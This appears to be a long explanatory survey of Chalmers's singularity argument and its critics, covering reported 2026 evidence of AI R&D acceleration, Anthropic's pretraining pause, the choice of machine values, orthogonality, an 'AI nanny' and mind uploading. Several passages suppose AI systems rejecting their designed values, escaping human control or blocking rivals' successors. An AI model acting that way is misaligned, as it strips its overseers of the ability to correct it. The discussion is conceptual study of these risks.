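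A later acceleration at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a better candidate. Staff of METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Anthropic's score on its own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

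METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but warned that this figure was very uncertain and that other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR had observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against two of Thorstad's grounds, at least for the near future.

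Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The score also mainly reflects well-specified tasks, where AI has improved most.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic may have been late to train reasoning models on a large scale. Responding to the assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments on LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) compared Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, and the best models overall did not speed up twice. A late start at Anthropic would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers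 are included, and METR's 80 percent is a judgement that does not rule it out.

Even if METR is right about the cause, an explosion requires more than a single increase in speed. In the hyperbolic case the growth rate must keep rising, whereas a useful new tool might raise it only once, from one steady rate to another. METR also measured progress per year, while Chalmers's thesis concerns progress per generation. If a company released new models twice as often, each with the same improvement as before, its yearly progress would double but its progress per generation would stay the same.

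Data from OpenAI show a much sharper break. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Writing for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

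Thorstad had cited the usual scaling laws as further evidence of diminishing returns. In these laws, loss falls as a power of inputs such as data and computing power, so if the inputs grow by a constant percentage a year, the loss falls more slowly each year. OpenAI's figures show the opposite trend, so something must have made the inputs grow faster or changed how efficiently the company used them. It is unclear from the figures whether people or machines were responsible.

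The slow decline before 2026 also needs explaining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that loss had barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. He also reported Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. If so, two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power would have taken effect within a few months. This explanation is plausible because a company executive had described the model released around the time of the break in similar terms.

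According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers found that OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend while two indexes of capability do not. They suggested that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI and noted that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. So a large improvement in one ingredient of AI need not make the finished system proportionately better, including at research.

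If OpenAI's loss curve fell because the company was catching up on delayed work, the decline should slow in 2027 once the company has worked through the backlog. If AI systems are finding the improvements, the decline should stay steep or steepen that year, even if computing power and the number of human researchers grow no faster than before.

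## What could prevent an intelligence explosion, and how to make one safer

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it shows only that machines could keep creating more intelligent machines, not that they will be created. Chalmers thought a failure to use this capacity was a more serious obstacle to a singularity than any limit on self-improvement, and he distinguished two kinds of cause. A situational defeater is an unfavourable circumstance, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. A motivational defeater is a lack of desire to create more intelligent systems, or a desire to prevent their creation. Either could arise before AI exists or at any later stage on the way to AI++.

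Chalmers could not rule out that a global war or a nanotechnological accident would end technological progress before AI arrived, or that AI systems would themselves cause a disaster. He noted that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run short of something, such as energy. But he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and thought these systems would probably find more. McDermott considered environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war a more important subject than the singularity. Chalmers replied that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

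Motivational defeaters could come from people or machines. People might lose interest as an intelligence explosion approached, or governments might use law, money or armed force to prevent it, though Chalmers doubted that governments could prevent it indefinitely. AI+ systems might decline to create successors because their designers had made them reluctant, or because they realised that successors would not be in their interest. They might also stop others from creating successors.

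Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. This was a personal judgement that he argued for only briefly, but it fits his view that resources would probably be sufficient and that several different parties might choose to stop. A motivational defeater works only if everyone able to proceed keeps refusing. Chalmers accepted that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating more intelligent systems would be enough to continue the explosion, provided that it came first, since otherwise existing AI+ systems might control it. When he discussed the matter at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff expected their government not to prevent AI, because prevention would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

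### Prinz's argument for inevitable doom

In the symposium, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that a catastrophe is predictable. He relied on an argument by Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, that at least one of three claims is true. Humanity will very probably die out before reaching a "posthuman" stage, or posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. As Chalmers reports it, Prinz's argument runs roughly as follows:

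1. If a singularity is likely, one has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings have created many simulated worlds.
2. Simulated beings then far outnumber unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated.
3. Our creators are likely to destroy us before we reach AI++ and become a threat to them.
4. So we will probably never reach AI++.

The first step leaves out Bostrom's second possibility, that advanced civilisations rarely simulate their past. Also, our reasons for thinking a singularity likely come from the physics and technology of our own world. If our world is a simulation, we may learn little from them about the world of its creators.

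Chalmers had some sympathy for Bostrom's argument but objected to its third step. He argued that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics afterwards, as scientists do when they leave programs running overnight. He thought a simulation nobody was watching would pose little danger to its creators, so they would have no reason to destroy its inhabitants.

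Both sides are guessing at the motives of beings they know almost nothing about. Creators who wanted only statistics might still switch our world off when they had enough data, but that is no particular reason to expect the end to come before AI++. Prinz also suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might destroy us first. Chalmers answered that he was content with a conclusion that held in the absence of defeaters. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, he argues that we cannot rule out that we live in a simulation, but that life in one can be roughly as good as life outside one.

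### A deliberate delay in 2026

Anthropic gave a small example of motivated restraint in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly so the company could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

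*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining. The model gave a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which the group thought a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because Anthropic continued its other research. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

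A waiting period might have a larger effect. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Lifland's estimates were similar, but both sets came from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other.

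None of these delays comes close to being a defeater in Chalmers's argument, which allows decades for each step after AI. Amodei considered a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose its benefits. He also believed that developers could make AI safe. Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wanted a pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. The two disagree largely about how long the safety problem will take to solve.

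In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of AI companies described the pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. Chalmers had heard a similar worry at West Point, but by 2026 it applied to companies as well as governments.

### Choosing the values of the first machines

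If nothing prevents an intelligence explosion, its outcome may depend largely on what the machines value. Chalmers discussed "internal constraints", or limits on how designers build an AI. One was to restrict its abilities, for example by making a system that answers questions but has no goals of its own. He thought this might be a useful first stage but did not expect it to last, because somebody would eventually build machines with the full range of human abilities.

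Chalmers preferred human-based AI to come first, by which he meant brain emulations or enhanced human brains. These systems would probably start with the basic values of the people they came from, but their values could still diverge. An emulation that valued its own survival might come to care more about emulations than about other people. Designers could also make many copies of one person or alter the copies' values. Even so, Chalmers thought people at least understood the imperfections of human values. He also recognised that other methods might succeed first and that deterring them was probably unrealistic. The success of machine learning so far supports this view.

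For AI that is not human-based, Chalmers suggested values such as human survival and well-being, obedience to human commands, scientific progress, peace and justice. Designers could make a machine value the fulfilment of human values, whatever those are, but it might then change our values into ones that are easier to satisfy. A machine that instead valued the same things people do might compete with us for them. Leaving a value out could also be disastrous. If a powerful machine valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence, Chalmers did not expect humans to survive in the long run.

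Instilling the chosen values is also difficult. A programmer who writes an AI that follows decision theory can specify its utility function, the rule that ranks outcomes for it. Someone who trains an AI can only reward certain kinds of action and hope that suitable values result. The values also have to survive every later generation of AI. Suppose that each generation has a 99 percent chance of passing them on intact, and that superintelligence takes 49 generations, as it would if each were 10 percent more intelligent than the last. The chance that the original values survive is then 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61 percent. At 95 percent per generation, it is only 8 percent.

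Yudkowsky and others had advocated provably friendly AI, whose designers could prove that it and all its descendants would keep certain benign values. Chalmers regarded this as an ideal but thought it optimistic to expect the first AI to be built this way. As a more modest precaution, he suggested giving the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating successors. People could study each generation before deciding whether to allow another, and could give the next one the same aversion. He called the result a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admitted it was far from foolproof.

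This would build a temporary motivational defeater into the machines. Amodei's waiting period has a similar purpose but restrains the companies, so it does not depend on training the machines' values successfully. Both precautions fail if a competitor omits them and gets ahead. Chalmers also considered external constraints. He thought that a superintelligence could not be perfectly isolated, but that testing early systems in virtual worlds would still be useful.

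### Whether intelligence brings better values

All this assumes that designers can combine intelligence with whatever values they choose. Chalmers associated that assumption with the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that reason does not determine what anyone ultimately wants. On this view, a perfectly rational being could value anything. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, held that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be moral.

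If Kant was right that rationality leads to morality, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, an intelligence explosion might also produce a "morality explosion." Chalmers thought later machines might then find the values people gave earlier machines irrational and reject them. That would make the later machines harder to control, but their new values might be better than ours. He was more sympathetic to Hume's opposing view, though not certain.

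The Kantian argument can fail at several points. A machine might be highly intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense, particularly if that rationality already includes moral concern. Intelligence might also influence a machine's values without making them moral. Even a perfectly moral machine might not be safe for us. Chalmers noted that someone who ties the value of a life to its intelligence and complexity could consider it objectively good for machines to replace humans.

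Bostrom developed the Humean side in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and named it the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, in principle, an agent with nearly any level of intelligence could have nearly any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis is compatible with much of what Kant believed. Even if moral truths motivate every fully rational being, a machine could be a superb planner without the part of rationality that responds to them.

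Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, defended the orthogonality thesis in 2013 by listing what its opponents would have to accept. They would have to say that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong desire to succeed could not build an efficient machine with certain goals. This is hard to believe of most goals. But a Kantian can still claim that intelligent machines tend to acquire good values, even if a determined designer could make an exception. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it neither refutes this weaker claim nor shows that dangerous values are likely.

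In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the usual case for catastrophe relies on two different notions of intelligence. The claim that machines will surpass us requires general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on and reconsider goals. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue given goals. If each premise is true only under its own notion of intelligence, the two together do not support the conclusion.

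Their objection is a good one against anyone who assumes without comment that a machine more intelligent than us in every way could have any goal. It is weaker against Chalmers's argument, because he defined intelligence by behaviour. The version of his argument that uses self-amplifying capacities also needs only machines that are good at designing better machines, which is an instrumental skill. A machine might also be able to reflect on its goals and give excellent answers to ethical questions, yet remain unmoved by those answers. Hume and Kant essentially disagreed about whether this is possible, so distinguishing two notions of intelligence clarifies their dispute but does not settle it.

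### An AI nanny, or the law

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed in the symposium building an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans that would monitor the world and prevent further attempts to build AI+ until people better understood the process and its risks.

Chalmers thought Goertzel's idea of an AI nanny deserved serious consideration, but he objected that a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time one exists, somebody will probably have built a more intelligent ordinary system, making the nanny obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but one breakaway group could produce a worse result than if nobody had tried to build a nanny. So before the nanny exists, Goertzel's plan requires much of the cooperation that the nanny is supposed to make unnecessary.

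Hanson doubted that people needed such strict control. He compared conflict between humans and machines to conflict between generations. Old people depend on the young to respect their savings, and often want the young to keep up family, religious or national loyalties. Law and contracts already protect retirement savings in rich countries, even among strangers. Hanson wanted courts to enforce bequests with conditions as well, so that an older generation could pay later ones to preserve particular loyalties. At 5 percent interest, a dollar left for 200 years becomes about 17,000 dollars, so even a small bequest could become a large incentive. Courts now enforce few such conditions because people dislike being ruled by "dead hands".

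Hanson's mechanism relies on the machines' interest in a stable legal order. If they depend on contracts with one another, they should be reluctant to break old ones, because that might weaken the whole system. He thought this would be much easier to achieve than proving that no descendant would ever have bad values, though he accepted that it would not work in every scenario. He also acknowledged that machines might make value conflicts milder, since people could copy minds directly or encode values explicitly.

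Chalmers replied that the difference in power between people and AI+ is far greater than that between old and young people. People might have too little to offer, and machines might have little incentive to respect human law. He noted that invaders often ignored the laws of indigenous societies, even though the two groups shared basic human motives. He concluded that Hanson's method could work only if the machines' values first fell within a suitable range.

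Hanson and Chalmers's disagreement about law depends partly on the form and speed of growth, on which they also disagreed. Hanson's proposal is most plausible if many machines of comparable power emerge gradually and need the same courts as people. Chalmers's objection is strongest if one system, or a small group, becomes powerful enough to do without those courts.

### Outgrowing the questions

In *Satori Before Singularity*, whose title uses the Zen term for awakening, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) argued that benevolent and psychopathic AI are both stereotypes based on modern Western values. He did not dismiss the danger from AI but wanted to describe another possible kind of mind. He reserved the term AI+ for a mind that nobody could produce just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous.

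Shanahan divided thought into stages by how a creature deals with appearance and reality. Infants and many animals do not distinguish the two. An ordinary adult does, and can test beliefs against evidence, but may never ask whether everything is an illusion. Shanahan called someone who does ask this, as Descartes did, reflective. Such a person comes to think of the self as a subject cut off from the world, and then has to explain how mind and matter are related.

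The philosopher Colin McGinn argued that humans cannot solve the problem of consciousness because they cannot form the necessary concepts. Shanahan instead blamed a habit of metaphysical thinking. People assume that there must be a fact about what consciousness is, yet neither evidence nor a new definition satisfies them. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy and on Buddhism, he described a "post-reflective" condition in which someone has fully confronted the questions and no longer feels a need to answer them. Few if any humans reach this condition, but an AI without our biological inheritance might.

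Shanahan linked the human sense of a separate self to fear of extinction, so a mind without that sense might also lack one common motive for conflict. But if Hume was right that intelligence does not determine goals, such a mind could still pursue almost any goal. Chalmers found it striking that Shanahan's superintelligences agreed with Shanahan's favourite philosophers, and joked that by the same reasoning they would certainly be dualists. He thought they were more likely to have insights nobody has anticipated, and that this might be the best hope of progress on the problem of consciousness.

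## Uploading, consciousness and survival

Even if superintelligent machines had good values, people would still need a place in a world with them. Chalmers saw four possibilities: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people and machines would have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lived in a virtual world. Chalmers thought many people would dislike this, since it would mean ignoring progress elsewhere. In inferiority, people would share a world with machines that almost certainly ran much faster than they did. The difference in speed might make this unworkable, and human lives would lose much of their significance. Chalmers preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves and live with the machines as peers.

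Brain enhancement might be a start, but Chalmers thought that to match the machines in the long run, people would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely and upload their minds to computers. Uploading would use the same brain emulation he had proposed as a route to AI. Only the emulation's behaviour mattered to that argument, but someone deciding whether to upload also needs to know whether the emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

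### Ways of uploading

Many writers expect destructive uploading, which destroys the original brain, to become feasible before other forms of uploading. In one version, technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the results into a computer model of how neurons behave.

Gradual uploading replaces the brain a little at a time. A tiny robot might attach itself to a neuron, learn to reproduce its behaviour, replace it and move on to the next. In nondestructive uploading, the original brain survives, perhaps because a scanner recorded it from outside. Chalmers noted in 2010 that no sufficiently detailed scanner was in prospect. Reconstructive uploading builds a copy of a person from records such as brain scans, genetic material, videos, writings and other people's testimony. The categories overlap, since gradual uploading usually destroys the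 brain too, but more slowly.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living things can have experiences, while functionalists hold that any system with the right causal organisation can, whatever it is made of. Chalmers favoured functionalism. He admitted that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but said the same is true of neurons. Without a known difference in principle between them, he thought the default should be that both can produce it.

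His main argument assumes that engineers could build a perfect functional copy of a brain, in which artificial parts reproduce the inputs and outputs of every neuron and any other relevant component. A computer program could be such a copy only if computers can simulate everything neurons do. Suppose that surgeons use such parts to replace someone's neurons one at a time. Each new part affects its neighbours exactly as the old one did, so the person behaves as before and need not notice the operation. By the end, nothing biological remains in the brain, and consciousness must have disappeared suddenly, faded gradually or persisted.

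If consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing one part took the person from full experience to none. The surgeons could repeat the operation but divide that part into ten smaller parts and replace each separately. Either consciousness would fade over the ten steps, or replacing a single smaller part would end it, and they could divide that part too. If consciousness never faded, a person's whole conscious life would eventually depend on one neuron or something even smaller, which Chalmers found extremely unlikely.

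If consciousness faded, the person would at some stage have lost part of it. They might see only in black and white while still describing colours correctly and insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers thought it implausible that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience. Bostrom had suggested in 2006 that the quantity of consciousness might decrease without any change in its quality. Chalmers replied that the amount of information in the experience would still have to fall either gradually or all at once, which raises the same two problems. He concluded that consciousness most plausibly persists throughout.

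The patient's report does not support this conclusion, because a perfect functional copy would say the same thing whether or not it was conscious. The argument relies instead on the assumption that a conscious being whose reasoning works normally cannot be so badly mistaken about its experience. Some blind patients with brain damage insist that they can see, but their brains no longer process information normally, whereas the half-replaced brain processes it exactly as before. The assumption is therefore reasonable, but a biological theorist can reject it without contradiction.

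If consciousness persists through the replacement, systems organised in the same way are all conscious. Chalmers used a further argument, from his 1996 book, to conclude that their experiences are also the same. He called consciousness an "organizational invariant", meaning that it depends only on how a system is organised. He thought being a computer is a property of the same kind, which is why a simulated computer is a computer. Wetness depends on what something is made of, so a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

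In *Simulation Scenarios*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) questioned the usual reasons for thinking that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of. He quoted Chalmers's claim that a perfect simulation of Chalmers's own brain and body would behave exactly as Chalmers does. Chalmers (2024) had answered an earlier version of the criticism in a debate about whether we live in a simulation, arguing that the simulation hypothesis does not require perfect simulations. Godfrey-Smith replied that he was criticising the reasons people give for their belief, and that the main ones are probably not good. Chalmers's answer also helps less with gradual replacement, where he stipulated that every new part works perfectly. If the parts were only approximate, the patient might notice a change, and the argument that consciousness would not fade would be weaker.

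By 2026, philosophers had also begun to discuss uploading in connection with mortal computation. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton uses this term for computing in which what a system has learned cannot be separated from its particular hardware. If brains work this way, a map of their connections might be useless in another medium. That would be a bigger problem for scanning than for gradual replacement, in which each new part learns a neuron's function by working beside it before replacing it.

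### Dennett, Kurzweil and Brown on consciousness

Chalmers combined functionalism with the view that consciousness involves a "further fact". On this view, someone could know everything about a brain's physical structure and still not know what its experiences are like. The usual example is the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the physical facts about colour vision but not what it is like to see red.

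Dennett called the target article "a mystery story of sorts", the mystery being why Chalmers held that consciousness is a further fact beyond the brain's functions. Dennett liked the replacement argument and thought it should have led Chalmers to give this view up, because if an exact functional copy must be conscious, there seems to be nothing left to explain once the functions are known. He also offered seven psychological explanations for Chalmers's resistance, including faith and fame.

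In his reply, Chalmers wrote that fading consciousness would be strange but not logically impossible. More importantly, the replacement argument shows only that a brain and its silicon copy are equally conscious. If physical knowledge of the brain doesn't explain its experiences, physical knowledge of the copy doesn't explain the copy's experiences either. People can therefore accept the whole argument whether or not they believe in this explanatory gap. This answers Dennett's objection, but it does not show that the gap exists.

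Chalmers also pointed out that Kurzweil held the same pair of views. Kurzweil accepted that explaining consciousness is a different problem from explaining what the brain does, and that attributing consciousness to anyone else takes a "leap of faith". But he thought machines that seemed conscious would almost certainly be conscious. His agreement makes Dennett's personal explanations less convincing, though it does not show that the combination is correct.

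The philosopher Richard Brown used simulations to attack Chalmers's argument from zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. Chalmers had long argued that if zombies are possible, consciousness is something beyond the physical. Brown assumed instead that consciousness is biological. If so, a perfect computer simulation of a person would not be conscious. But within a simulated world that followed our physics, it would be a physical duplicate of the person. It would therefore be a zombie, and its possibility would be compatible with materialism.

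Chalmers replied that the simulated person is not a physical duplicate, since it consists of silicon processes and has no neurons. To other inhabitants of the simulated world, its brain would appear to have the same structure as ours, but the similarity is only functional. Biological theorists already accept that something could function like a person without being conscious, so Brown's case does not advance the dispute about zombies. Chalmers did accept Brown's point about creatures whose minds run on a separate program from their simulated world. Such creatures would find no brains controlling their bodies and would conclude that mind and matter are distinct, even if none of them was conscious.

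### Two arguments about survival

An upload of you might be conscious and still be somebody else. A molecule-for-molecule twin of you would be organised exactly as you are and would have the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed you and spared the twin, you would be dead. The same organisation may therefore be enough for consciousness but not for personal identity.

Chalmers gave one argument for pessimism and one for optimism, and acknowledged that much of his discussion extended the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit, particularly *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the pessimistic argument, a scanner uploads Dave without harming his brain. Two conscious beings now exist, the biological BioDave and the digital DigiDave. BioDave would naturally keep Dave's possessions and friends and regard DigiDave as a copy. The argument then runs:

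1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not identical to Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not identical to Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.

The optimistic argument begins with gradual uploading. Surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work the same way, so after 100 months his brain is entirely artificial. Daveₙ is the person after *n* months, so Dave₀ is the original Dave.

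1. For every *n* below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is identical to Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.

The second line follows from the logic of identity, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who rejects the first line has to say that losing 1 percent of a brain, or a single neuron if the steps are smaller, can end a person's existence. Neurons die all the time, so we might then be dying regularly without noticing. An opponent can instead say that identity is sometimes indeterminate or that survival comes in degrees, as baldness does. Dave would then die slowly over the 100 months. Chalmers objected that, by the same reasoning, the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be slowly killing us.

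He then shortened the process from years to hours, minutes and seconds, since no particular speed seems to mark the difference between life and death. The last steps give the argument for instant uploading:

1. Dave survives gradual uploading as Dave₁₀₀.
2. If he survives gradual uploading, he survives instant destructive uploading as DigiDave.
3. So he survives instant destructive uploading as DigiDave.

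In Chalmers's best case for gradual uploading, Dave stays conscious throughout, so one unbroken stream of experience links the old brain to the new one. The case weakens as the upload gets faster. If a moment of experience lasts a tenth of a second, an hour-long upload replaces 1/36,000 of the brain in each moment, a one-second upload replaces a tenth, and an instant upload replaces everything at once. This is a reason to treat instant uploading differently, even if nobody can say exactly where the difference begins.

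The pessimistic and optimistic arguments cannot both be sound, because they reach opposite conclusions about destructive uploading. Chalmers thought the pessimist's best reply was that the intermediate stages matter. Most people would say that a ship whose planks are replaced one by one remains the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. He was unsure how much this shows about people, since the question about the ship may only be about how to use a word.

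One way for an optimist to answer the argument from BioDave is to adopt a closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. That is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave if he does not, so the argument's second premise is false. But whether Dave survives as DigiDave then depends on what happens to somebody else. If a technician in another room forgot to destroy the original brain, DigiDave would not be Dave, although nothing about DigiDave himself would be different.

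It is worse to simply insist that DigiDave is Dave even when BioDave survives. BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and if both are Dave, they are the same person, even though they have different bodies and soon have different thoughts.

Chalmers thought the best reply was to treat nondestructive uploading as fission, the splitting of one person into two. Parfit discussed a case in which surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into separate bodies and both continue to function. Neither person is identical to the original, but Parfit held that the original is related to both in the way that matters in survival. Dave could likewise survive as both BioDave and DigiDave. On this view, an optimist can accept that DigiDave is not strictly identical to Dave and deny that this is bad news. Fission leaves a practical problem, because if Dave survives equally as both, it is unclear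 why BioDave alone should keep Dave's house.

### Must a person follow a continuous path?

In the symposium, the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubted that anyone could survive uploading. They argued that a person who survived destructive uploading might move from a biological body in Australia to a computer in the United States without passing through any place in between, and that objects do not move like this.

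Chalmers answered with the example of Yale University, which he said moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in 1713. He admitted he did not know the details, but it is easy to imagine that officials issued a decree and the university was at once in New Haven, without travelling along the road. Electronic databases can also move by copying and deletion. So the general claim that no object can jump from one place to another is false.

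The real history fits his discussion even better. The college's trustees voted in 1716 to move it from Saybrook to New Haven, but a dissenting group of students continued their studies at Wethersfield for a couple of years. For a time, two groups could each claim to be the college, much as BioDave and DigiDave could each claim to be Dave. People settled the dispute over the college by votes and negotiation, but it is hard to believe that a vote could settle whether Dave is alive.

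Corabi and Schneider might reply that people are fundamental and universities are not. Chalmers pointed out that they cannot give this reply, because they meant their argument to work even if people are wholly material. A better reply is that a person is a living organism, and organisms need a continuous history even though they are not fundamental. The Yale example does not refute that view, but anyone who holds it already has a biological theory of identity and does not need the argument from discontinuity.

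They also argued against gradual uploading, because they thought there would be a dramatic moment when the computer assembled the data and a copy came into existence. Chalmers replied that no such moment occurs, because the system is 99 percent biological, then 98 percent, and so on, with a working mind present at every stage. Surgeons also could not easily upload one person gradually to two places. If both sets of new parts worked together with the remaining brain, they would most naturally count as one system. A backup that had no effect on the brain would not be part of the person. If the two sets later separated, that would be another case of fission.

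### Surviving without a lasting self

These disputes rest on the question of what sort of fact survival is. Suppose you knew every physical and mental fact about Dave and DigiDave at each moment. On the further-fact view of identity, you might still not know whether Dave had survived. On the deflationary view, you would have nothing left to discover, because Dave has certain biological, causal and psychological connections to later beings, and none of these is "the" relation of survival.

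Chalmers did not know whether there is a further fact about personal identity. He was more confident that there is one about consciousness, because he thought we can be certain that we are conscious, but not that a single self lasts over time. If there is a further fact about identity, gradual uploading probably preserves the person, while the status of destructive uploading is unclear. If there is not, gradual uploading is nearly as good as ordinary life, and destructive uploading is reasonably close. In that case, waking up in the morning would not involve the survival of a lasting self either, so a person would have less to lose by uploading. Gradual uploading is the safest choice on both views, and Chalmers wrote that he would be happy to undergo it if his biological brain became too slow by comparison.

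The philosopher Barry Dainton also relied on continuity of consciousness, but he thought it ruled out both the view that identity requires a further fact and the view that identity is empty, because an unbroken stream of experience would guarantee identity. Chalmers answered that continuity might be our best guide to identity without guaranteeing it, since we can imagine one self replacing another in the middle of a stream.

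Dreamless sleep is an obvious difficulty for theories like Dainton's. He therefore counted experiences before and after sleep as continuous if they would have belonged to a single stream had the person been conscious in between. Gradual uploading meets this condition, but destructive uploading does not. Chalmers suspected that supposing the person had stayed conscious could change the answer. Perhaps one self would have lasted through an unbroken stream, but the interruption produced a second.

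The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *She won’t be me*, accepted the most deflationary view, that nobody survives even from one moment to the next. Chalmers had called this a pessimistic way of putting the view, but she found it "rather liberating and thrilling". In her view, a body produces many short-lived selves, so after looking out of the window for a while, she thanked an earlier self for leaving her a cup of coffee. These selves resemble one another because they share the body's memories and habits.

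Blackmore still had reasons to care about the future. She wanted her projects to succeed and other people to be happy, including whoever would wake up with a headache if she drank another glass of wine. But these reasons favour her own future selves over other people less strongly than most of us favour ours. For example, someone could want an upload to finish their book, but a capable stranger might do just as well. She also doubted that uploading was likely and expected people to merge gradually with the machines they already depended on.

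In his reply, Chalmers moved closer to her position. He was now somewhat sceptical that a lasting self exists. Without one, he thought, special concern for our own future might have no rational basis, but he found this concern impossible to give up. If people came to care about their future uploads as they now care about their future biological selves, he wrote, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival.

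### What philosophers answered in 2009 and 2020

Chalmers cited a survey of 931 professional philosophers that he and David Bourget had conducted in 2009 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. The survey had a question about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys someone and builds an exact physical duplicate from new matter, but none about uploading. Of the respondents, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 percent that the person dies. The answers varied greatly with respondents' theories of personal identity.

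| Theory of identity | Share of respondents | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological continuity | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reported a larger survey from 2020 that did cover uploading, described as replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of the roughly one thousand philosophers who answered, 27.5 percent accepted or leaned towards survival and 54.2 percent towards death. For teletransportation, the figures were 35.2 percent for survival and 40.1 percent for death.

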